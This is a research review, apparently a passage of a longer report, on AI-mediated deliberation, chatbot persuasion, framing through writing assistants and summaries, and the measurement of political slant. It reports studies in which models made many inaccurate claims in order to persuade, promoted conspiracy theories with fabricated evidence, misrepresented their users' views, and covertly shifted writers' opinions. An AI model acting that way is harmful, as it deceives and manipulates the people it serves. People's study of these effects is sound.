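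A closer descendant is the public website Habermolt, which Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe and evaluate in *Habermolt*. One of them, Michiel Bakker, also helped to lead the work on the Habermas Machine. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them, stores their views and takes part in discussions while they are away. The agents write and rank candidate statements, and the Schulze method selects the winner. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations.

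The agents did not always represent their users' individual views. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unprompted began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions were more varied when the agent had interviewed its user about the topic, although there were only 33 such opinions. Users can correct what their agent writes, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion.

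Organisers of real assemblies are cautious. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar processes worldwide. The organisation, which promotes these processes, encourages experiments with technology but writes in *New Paper* that AI should not replace human facilitators. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation well.

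### Agreement that hides a conflict

Everyone may be able to sign a statement because it leaves out what they disagree about. Suppose the model had offered Ana, Ben and Chloe a fourth statement: "Our streets should be safe for everyone, and people also need to get to work on time." Each of them might rank it second, behind their own favourite. Ben and Chloe would prefer it to "everywhere", Ana and Chloe would prefer it to "keep", and Ana and Ben would prefer it to "near schools". It would therefore win every comparison by two to one.

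The three residents do agree with that sentence, so it is accurate. It is also framing by selection, because a councillor who read it would not learn that the residents want three incompatible things. The voting rule worked correctly and found the most widely acceptable text on offer, but leaving things out can make a text more acceptable.

There is little sign that this happened much in the UK experiments, since outside raters found the machine's statements more informative than the human ones. But those groups had five people each, and in their later essay the developers concede that larger groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

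Low and colleagues found some evidence of this on Habermolt. They used ten methods to write a single statement for each of ten deliberations and had two language models judge the results. Habermolt's own method produced the statements that best suited the participants. But the two judges gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale of how easily a policymaker could act on them. Simply instructing a model to be specific produced scores of 3.9 and 2.9.

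Low and colleagues conclude that designers must trade acceptability against substance, but the size of the trade-off depends on the judge. One judge preferred the specific statement to a standard summary in only 26% of comparisons, against 62% for the website's method. For the other judge the figures were 87% and 93%, so being specific made a statement only slightly less acceptable. People did not rate any of the statements, and ten deliberations is a small sample.

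Palomo Hernández's more basic objection is that the Habermas Machine cannot end with a finding that positions are irreconcilable. It always returns a statement, and its success depends on people endorsing that statement. Palomo Hernández also argues that the developers misread Habermas, for whom people must be open to agreement when they argue but need not reach it. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), similarly questions what kind of agreement an automated consensus generator can produce.

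Tessler and colleagues reply that people who endorse a statement need not share a single view, and may accept it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". The later essay adds that such a system could write where the group agrees and where it disagrees. For the three residents, it might write: "We all accept a lower limit near schools. We disagree about other streets, where Ana wants 20 mph and Ben wants no change." The councillor would learn far more from this than from the sentence about safe streets.

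This reply shows that the design permits honest statements of disagreement, but not that it favours them. The system selects statements it predicts people will endorse, and Ben might well rank the vague sentence above one that records him as the obstacle. The developers have published their data, so other researchers could count how many winning statements name an unresolved disagreement. A designer could also require every statement to name one.

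Part of Palomo Hernández's criticism applies less well to the current system. He objects that the machine treats fairness as maximising the group's total satisfaction, but the evidence for this comes from a 2022 predecessor that averaged predicted levels of agreement. The 2024 version uses rankings instead, so people with intense preferences get no extra weight. His point that participants never exchange reasons still holds. Participants who change their minds are responding to the machine's summary of other people's arguments, and they can't question the people who made them.

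Human organisers shape conclusions as well. Oleart and Palomo Hernández describe how staff at European Union citizens' panels summarised the discussions, pooled the groups' proposals and drew up the final list for a vote, and note that the staff's biases could affect the outcome. Using AI for this work adds a risk of uniformity, because one model's typical phrasing could appear in the text produced for every group in a country.

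### What happens to the minority's view

Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine gave too little weight to minority opinions. They used a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and drew a line between the representations of a sentence that agreed with the proposal and one that disagreed. They placed each person's opinion and each group statement along that line, then estimated how much the majority and the minority had each influenced the statement.

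Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their views a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36, probably because the first draft suited the majority and the minority had more to criticise. On this evidence, the machine gave dissenting views at least as much weight as the dissenters' share of the group.

The measure has limits. A person's position on the line correlated only moderately (0.64) with the position they had given in the survey. More importantly, a single line shows which way a text leans but not which reasons it contains. Suppose four people stand at 80 on a scale from 0 (against a plan) to 100 (in favour), and one stands at 20. A proportionate statement would sit at 68, the average. It could reach 68 by reporting the dissenter's worry about late buses or by saying that the majority "cautiously support" the plan. Both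 versions would score the same, but only the first would preserve the dissenter's argument.

Opinions also shifted toward the majority overall. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Random changes of mind would tend to shrink the majority, since it has more people to lose. Some dissenters may have found the statement convincing, while others may have given way to a text labelled as the group's opinion. Tessler and colleagues found that groups which saw more majority-leaning statements did not move further toward the majority, which suggests that simple repetition was not the cause. According to the later essay, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure, although people do not always notice what has influenced them.

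Experiments on workplace-style groups suggest that having a machine convey a minority's view can also disadvantage the minority, even when the machine does so faithfully. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes a system that protects junior members from reprisals by letting them send dissenting opinions privately, then presenting these to the group as the AI's own. But *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior members often discounted messages from the AI, and juniors felt less ownership of opinions it had rephrased. When the group ignored counterarguments that the AI had raised by itself, juniors felt there was less room for their concerns.

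Minority views would be harder to preserve in larger groups. The developers propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then repeating the process with clusters of tables. Suppose 100 residents share an objection and sit one to a table. If every table's statement omits the objection, a view held by a tenth of the residents disappears before the second round, because later rounds use only the tables' statements. If the same 100 people filled ten tables of their own, their objection would reach the second round in ten statements. The developers note that participants could inspect the statements at every level, which would at least let the dissenters see where their objection was lost.

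## What makes a chatbot persuasive, and the cost in accuracy

Much of the optimism about depolarising chatbots goes back to an experiment on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had been too weak and too general. Psychologists had often argued instead that belief in these theories meets emotional needs and therefore resists evidence. In three rounds of conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argued against the particular theory each participant believed. A control group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20%, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect lasted at least two months.

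In 2026 *Science* attached a warning to the article. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis and the article applied different screening rules, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected dataset, released that September, covers 2,044 believers and still shows a reduction of about 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

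The finding has held up in other settings. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and most of the changes made little difference. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found the effect even when participants thought the chatbot was human. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that the method also works on newly emerging theories. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations that checked these claims reduced confidence in them more than a plain statement that the claims were wrong. Tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring the information.

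One of these experiments also changed how people felt about a group. Rand's *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* describes a study of 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Debunking weakened the belief, and people who had viewed Jews unfavourably came to view them more favourably. Arguments about policy mostly failed to make people warmer toward their opponents. This may be because an antisemitic theory is a belief about the disliked group, unlike an opinion on aid to Ukraine.

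Unlike most conspiracy theories, most policy questions have no right answer, so a chatbot can argue either side of them.

### Size, training, prompts and personal data

The largest study of what makes a chatbot persuasive on policy is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in December 2025. Its three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes and then rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings from a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Under average conditions it was 9.4 points. (Conversations also moved people 41% to 52% further than a 200-word message did, an advantage that Argyle and colleagues had not found.)

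Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adding about 1.6 points. But size predicted persuasiveness poorly among commercial models. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, both of which are probably larger. It also beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, although the two differ only in post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from its main body of text.

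Hackenburg and colleagues then tried two ways of training models specifically to persuade. The simpler way was to have a model imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which made no significant difference. The other used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the user. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the user saw only the one predicted to move them most. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for models whose code is openly available, but only 0.6 for commercial models.

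Training raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Meta's Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, according to the study's 2025 preprint. This is probably the 51% gain mentioned in the abstract. The training made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so a group that wanted a persuasive chatbot would not need a large company's model or have to work around its safeguards.

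The choice of prompt mattered about as much. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people 8.3 points. One told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, 27% more and the best result of eight strategies. Deep canvassing did worse than the simple instruction, as did moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values. The prejudice-reducing chatbots described earlier used one or both of these techniques. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the techniques may still work well for human canvassers.

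Giving the model personal information about the user added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. This is consistent with the weak results for tailoring in the American experiments, and suggests that collecting personal data would do little to make a depolarising chatbot more effective.

### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the chatbot makes in a conversation. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75% among the commercial models.

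Prompts were assigned at random, so the facts-and-evidence prompt did cause more persuasion. The extra claims may not be the reason, because the prompt may also have made replies longer or more confident. Across prompts, the correlation between density of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but the 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to nearly perfect.

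*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a causal test. It compared newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with several kinds of human persuader. The strongest were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than these debaters did. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in less than a second.

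The researchers then made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying how it had beaten them. The models' advantage therefore depends on how much and how fast they write. The experiment reduced words, speed and claims together, so it cannot show which matters most, though the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did.

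### More persuasion, less accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 of the chatbots' claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall, but the share was lower for most of the methods that increased persuasion.

| Change to the chatbot | Persuasive effect (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
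|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Facts-and-evidence prompt | +2.3 | −10 to −16 |
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

*The second row gives the average persuasive effect across models, but the accuracy of GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o only. The last two rows are for openly available models.*

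Newer commercial models were not reliably more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate. That was about the same share as for the small Llama model and 13 percentage points higher than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation. Such a chatbot would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, under average conditions. That is almost seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

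These figures do not show that the false claims persuaded people. A model pressed for more facts may run out of those it can state reliably. To test whether false claims persuade, the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims, which is better evidence that the errors are a by-product.

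In the experiments with debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05) to whether people felt that their partner had made things up. Inaccurate claims apparently persuade by adding to the number of claims made, and users cannot be relied on to catch them.

### Arguing for the conspiracy theory

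*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for or against it. GPT-4o with its normal safeguards raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when arguing against it. The difference in size between the two effects was small enough to be chance. Participants also thought that the chatbot promoting the theory made stronger arguments.

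Telling the model to use only accurate arguments reduced the rise in belief to 4.6 points, while debunking stayed about as effective. In 15% of the conversations where the model was told to promote a theory under this rule, it did not do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts.

Four newer models had no such rule and were explicitly allowed to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the researchers told them to promote a theory.

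| Model | Change in belief (points) | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, which shows that a capable model will not necessarily comply. Among the three models that mostly complied, the one with the smallest share of false claims was the most persuasive. The models differ in many other ways, but this result also suggests that false claims are not especially persuasive.

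A second conversation that corrected the false claims reduced belief to below where it had started, so the damage was reversible, at least in the short term. But such a correction requires someone to know that the first conversation was misleading.

### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before elections in the US, Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). The table shows how many more people said they would vote for a candidate after talking to that candidate's chatbot than after talking to the rival's.

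| Election | Candidate | Difference in vote intention (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| US, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Each figure compares two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so the effect of one chatbot alone is smaller. In the US, the share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points during a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and Trump's share rose by 1.4 points during a conversation with the pro-Trump chatbot.

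Facts mattered here too, though less consistently than in the UK study. When Lin and colleagues told the Canadian chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the effect on votes for Poilievre fell from 9.8 percentage points to about 3. They found no significant fall for Carney or for either Polish candidate.

In all three countries, the chatbots supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute the difference to "imbalances in what the models 'know'". AI did the fact-checking, so bias in the checker could also contribute to the difference, although such checkers have agreed closely with human ones.

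A chatbot that tries to move everyone toward the political middle could have the same imbalance. It would give left-wing users right-leaning arguments and right-wing users left-leaning ones. If its right-leaning claims were less accurate, left-wing users would receive worse information, even though the system prompt was the same for both groups.

### Actions, and effects after the conversation

People who change their answers on a rating scale may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 UK adults, in which chatbots urged people to sign real petitions. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

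Giving people information about the issue was the best way to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most also didn't get the most people to sign. The two experiments tested only 15 and eight versions, so they could have missed a modest relationship between the two effects. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

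Lin and colleagues found something similar in the US, where the chatbots for Harris and Trump raised the stated likelihood of voting among their own candidate's supporters by 2.4 and 2.6 points respectively on a 100-point scale. A persuasive chatbot can mobilise committed people on each side without bringing the sides together. And a chatbot that moderates opinions may leave behaviour unchanged.

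The effects on attitudes fade. In the study of 707 issues, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. About a third of the effect on voters remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In the experiments with debaters and other human persuaders, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when participants were followed up five to ten months later, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

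The researchers in all three UK studies paid their participants, and they caution that the conditions that made the chatbots most persuasive, long conversations full of facts, may be hard to reproduce with unpaid users. Participants in Lin's experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. It is unclear whether people would be easier or harder to persuade without that warning.

### A chatbot rewarded for moving people

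None of these methods depends on which position the chatbot argues for, so an operator might turn an effective depolarising chatbot into a partisan one just by changing that position.

Training a depolarising chatbot to move people also risks making it less accurate, even if its operator means well and never tells it to lie. Suppose a company scores drafts only by how far it expects them to move a user toward the midpoint. One draft makes three accurate claims, and another makes nine claims, three of which are false. A scoring model trained on real conversations will probably give the second draft a higher score, because users respond to the number of claims and rarely notice errors. Users would then become more moderate partly because of false claims.

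A developer could reduce this risk by fact-checking the drafts before scoring them, or by supplying fact-checked arguments in the system prompt, as Walter did. Both would probably make the chatbot less persuasive if they left it with fewer claims to make.

Accuracy rules protect users less on policy questions than on conspiracy theories. About nine in ten of the theories that Costello and Pelrine's participants named were false, so a chatbot limited to accurate claims had trouble promoting them. On immigration, both sides have accurate arguments, so the same rule would let a chatbot push users either way.

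## How accurate AI text shifts opinion through framing

A text can change its readers' opinions even if it contains no argument or false statement. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested this with 1,912 US adults. Each person read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, which had instructions to write as a historian and teacher but none to take a side. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

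The researchers also had GPT-4o write two deliberately slanted versions by giving it liberal or conservative opinions drawn from survey data. These summaries were accurate too.

| Summary | Average opinion (1–5) | Difference from Wikipedia (d) | Groups that moved significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 | None taken singly |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 | Liberals, moderates and conservatives |
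| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 | Conservatives |

The default summaries had very little effect on any one reader. The average rose by 0.1 points, the same as if one reader in ten had moved one step along the scale and the rest hadn't moved. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the GPT-4o reader would be the more liberal about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Participants answered straight after reading, so the experiment didn't measure whether this small effect lasted.

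The default result is also less secure than the others. It was statistically significant in the whole sample but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis gave moderate evidence of no effect within each group, which is hard to reconcile with an effect overall. Because the experiment compares two texts, it can't show by itself that GPT-4o's was the slanted one. However, Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to give a liberal framing to a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, even with a plainer prompt.

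The liberal summaries moved all three groups by nearly the same amount (0.18 to 0.21 points), so the gap between liberals and conservatives stayed about the same. The conservative summaries widened the gap, because they moved conservatives 0.17 points to the right and apparently left liberals where they were. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative prompt may have conflicted with the model's own leanings. If so, the conservative text may have been less convincing.

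### Suggestions that arrive while people write

Autocomplete tools put the framing into the user's own sentences. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues had 2,582 people write short essays in two experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, about 24 words long and always in favour of the tests, which they could insert by pressing tab. A second group wrote without help, and a third read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

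People who wrote with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. That is nearly five times the shift from the default history summaries, though here the researchers had told the model which side to take. Reading the arguments as a list had a weaker effect, whereas in the persuasion experiments by Walter and by Argyle and colleagues, plain text did about as well as a conversation.

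The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions, so seeing a suggestion in the middle of a sentence may be enough to shift opinion. These users selected themselves, so they may differ from the rest. But people who disagreed with the suggestions were presumably the most likely to reject them, which would make the shift in this group look smaller than it was.

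In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", and the assistant, now based on GPT-4, completed the sentence with a claim that the death penalty should be illegal because the Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Compared with the opinions they had given weeks earlier, participants who used the assistant moved toward its side, while those who wrote alone did not.

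About three quarters of those given the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in opinion. Mor Naaman, who led the team, said "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

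A possible reason is that a warning doesn't supply what the suggestions leave out. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, found that they accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant chose which ideas they saw. A writer might agree with two arguments for a policy and two against it. If the assistant offers only the first two, the writer will accept both and produce a one-sided essay without accepting anything they disagree with. Writers also reworked the suggestions in their own tone and tied them to their own experience, which makes the framing harder to recognise later as someone else's. The study doesn't establish cause and effect. Williams-Ceci mentions other explanations, such as that people adjust their opinion to match what they have just written, and the experiments were not designed to distinguish between them.

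An earlier experiment by an overlapping team gave a similar result. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. An assistant biased in either direction changed both the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the participants' answers to a survey afterwards.

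In all these experiments, the researchers biased the assistant on purpose, but ordinary editing tools may have a milder version of the problem. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues found in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) that language models systematically altered the direction of users' posts on contested topics, even when told to keep the meaning. In their simulations, these small changes added up across a population. The assistant that reworded messages between gun-policy opponents may have altered them in a similar way.

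### Summaries of search results

Many people now see AI text at the top of their search results without asking a chatbot anything. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that emphasised benefits, some had one that emphasised harms, and the control group's had none. The table gives the difference from the control group as an effect size, where positive numbers mean a more favourable view.

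| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude toward the issue | 0.25* | −0.27* |
| Intention to act accordingly | 0.09 | −0.21* |
| Support for related policies | 0.04 | −0.23* |

*An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.*

Xu and colleagues conclude that the summaries influenced all three outcomes, but this relies on a test that combines summaries of benefits with summaries of harms. Taken separately, the summaries of benefits had a statistically significant effect only on attitudes. The difference in effect between the two kinds was not significant either, so the results don't show that summaries of harms persuade better.

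A summary of harms changed attitudes slightly more at the top of the page than in the middle (d = 0.17). For summaries of benefits, the difference could easily be chance, and position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the issue and on people who trusted AI more. The experiment shows that a slanted summary can change attitudes, but not whether it matters that the summary came from an AI system, because no page had a human editor's paragraph in the same position.

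### Percentages and the appearance of balance

Summaries of online discussions affect perceived polarisation more directly, because they describe what other people think. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) had 144 people read simulated discussion threads on political topics. One AI tool displayed the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, and another summarised the discussion in prose.

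Seeing the percentages made participants conform more to the majority view than reading the comments alone did. The prose summaries made polarised threads look more balanced than they were, and participants changed their opinions less. According to a review of the paper on CHI 2026 map, GPT-4.5 had written the comments, the participants were American, and neither tool significantly affected people's willingness to join in. With so few participants and artificial threads, these results are at best suggestive of what would happen on a real platform.

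Percentages and prose summaries can both mislead readers when they are used to reduce polarisation by describing disagreement. A percentage taken from a thread describes only the people who commented. If eight of ten commenters want to ban something, the display shows 80%, and a reader may shift toward a majority view that might not exist outside the thread. A prose summary that gives each side a paragraph lowers perceived polarisation even when the two sides are far apart.

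Accurate poll figures can bring people's opinions closer together or push them further apart, depending on whether the figures are split by party. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, and the parties are the same size. A chart could show the figure for each party, or a single figure of 45% for everyone. *Polarizing Political Polls* (2023), which did not involve AI, tested both kinds of chart. People who saw the opinion of all US adults moved toward it, while people who saw the parties separately moved toward their own party. Some charts showed policies as much less popular than they were, and viewers moved toward those numbers too. The paper suggests that charts of national opinion might reduce polarisation. Similarly, a chatbot that tells users where each party stands, like the one in the megastudy, might correct their view of opponents while moving them closer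 to their own party's average.

*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments on simulated platforms. AI summaries of a thread improved the quality of users' comments, but users took part less and their comments moved closer to the content of the summary.

A noticeable slant can change which concerns readers find important without changing their opinion on what should be done. For *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers passed a text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker through a long chain of AI retellings. The arguments on each side survived, but readers rated the final version less balanced than the original (4.46 against 6.46 on a seven-point scale). Readers of this version also gave more weight to safety concerns. Yet after one reading, support for hosting the speaker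 was almost the same for both versions (4.71 and 4.84, a difference well within chance).

### Measuring slant with matched requests

The slant of a single answer is hard to judge, because every answer has to select and emphasise. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) judge answers in pairs. They give a model the same request about two subjects that play similar roles on opposite sides of politics, such as socialism and capitalism, and compare how it treats them.

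The main example compares GPT-5.5's responses to requests to criticise Christianity and Islam. The model strongly criticises Christianity and lists ten kinds of harm, from covering up abuse to political authoritarianism, many of which it attributes to the religion or its institutions. When asked about Islam, it declines to make a blanket attack on that or any religion. It then criticises particular laws, governments and extremist movements, and stresses that nearly two billion Muslims hold widely varying beliefs. Many readers would find either answer reasonable on its own, and the unequal treatment shows only when the two are side by side.

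The full test has 50 pairs of subjects. Phan and colleagues put each pair through five request templates, such as "Argue that [subject] is [good]", with four words in the last slot (good, bad, right and wrong), which makes 1,000 pairs of requests per model. An AI judge then produces two scores:

- *Sentiment consistency* compares the two answers in a pair. The judge looks for differences in rhetoric, using a list of 38 techniques such as hedging only the claims that favour one side, and decides whether the pair shows no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
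- *Helpfulness consistency* rates each answer separately as helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful.

A model could easily game either score alone. If it answered every request with the same cautious paragraph about complex issues and many perspectives, its rhetoric would be perfectly even but it would help nobody. It could also get full marks for helpfulness by uncritically writing whatever each user asked for. Phan and colleagues expect such a model to do badly on sentiment because each answer would be slanted. That result is less certain, because a model that argued equally hard for both sides would be treating them alike, which the sentiment score is supposed to reward.

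The name of the helpfulness score is also misleading, because the score measures how much help a model gives, not how evenly it gives it. If the three grades count as 0, 50 and 100, a model that fully helps the left and refuses the right scores 50, the same as a model that gives everyone partial help.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
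| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

None of the leading models reached 50% on sentiment consistency. A system prompt made one model more even-handed, but partly by making it more guarded. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that its developer, Anthropic, uses on its own website, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

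Phan and colleagues got better results with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. They trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on roughly 500 prompts for each of the two goals. For every topic in the sentiment prompts, another model had written one left-leaning and one right-leaning example. A judge placed each new answer on a scale from 1 (like the left example) to 5 (like the right one), and answers at 3 earned the highest score.

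To stop the model from reaching 3 by saying nothing, the researchers multiplied this reward by a second one for usefulness. In a made-up example, a perfectly balanced refusal would get 1 × 0 = 0, while a useful answer that leaned slightly would get 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. If they had added the rewards, the refusal would still have got 1.

The trained model's score also rose from 82% to 98% on a test released by Anthropic, which checks whether a model treats matched requests from the two sides comparably. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 already scored 90% or 91%, but all three did poorly on sentiment consistency. A model can evidently help both sides about equally often while writing about them differently.

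### Whether the scores can be trusted

AI models wrote the examples, scored the answers in training and graded the final test. Phan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 in the test, so the trained model could not succeed merely by learning one judge's quirks. The ranking of models also stayed the same with other leading models as judges. But GPT-5.5 graded its own answers too, and the judges may all rate the same loaded phrase as neutral, which comparing them won't reveal. In the persuasion research, the fact-checking models could be compared with professional fact-checkers. For slant, the nearest equivalent would be a panel of people from across the political spectrum.

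The examples are a weak point, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge, because the midpoint between them defines balance. On a scale of opinion from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), if the left example sits at −4 and the right one at 8, the model learns to aim for 2. The researchers used AI models to audit the examples but did not test any written and labelled by humans. The rankings are therefore more informative than the percentages, which depend on how much difference a particular judge counts as bias.

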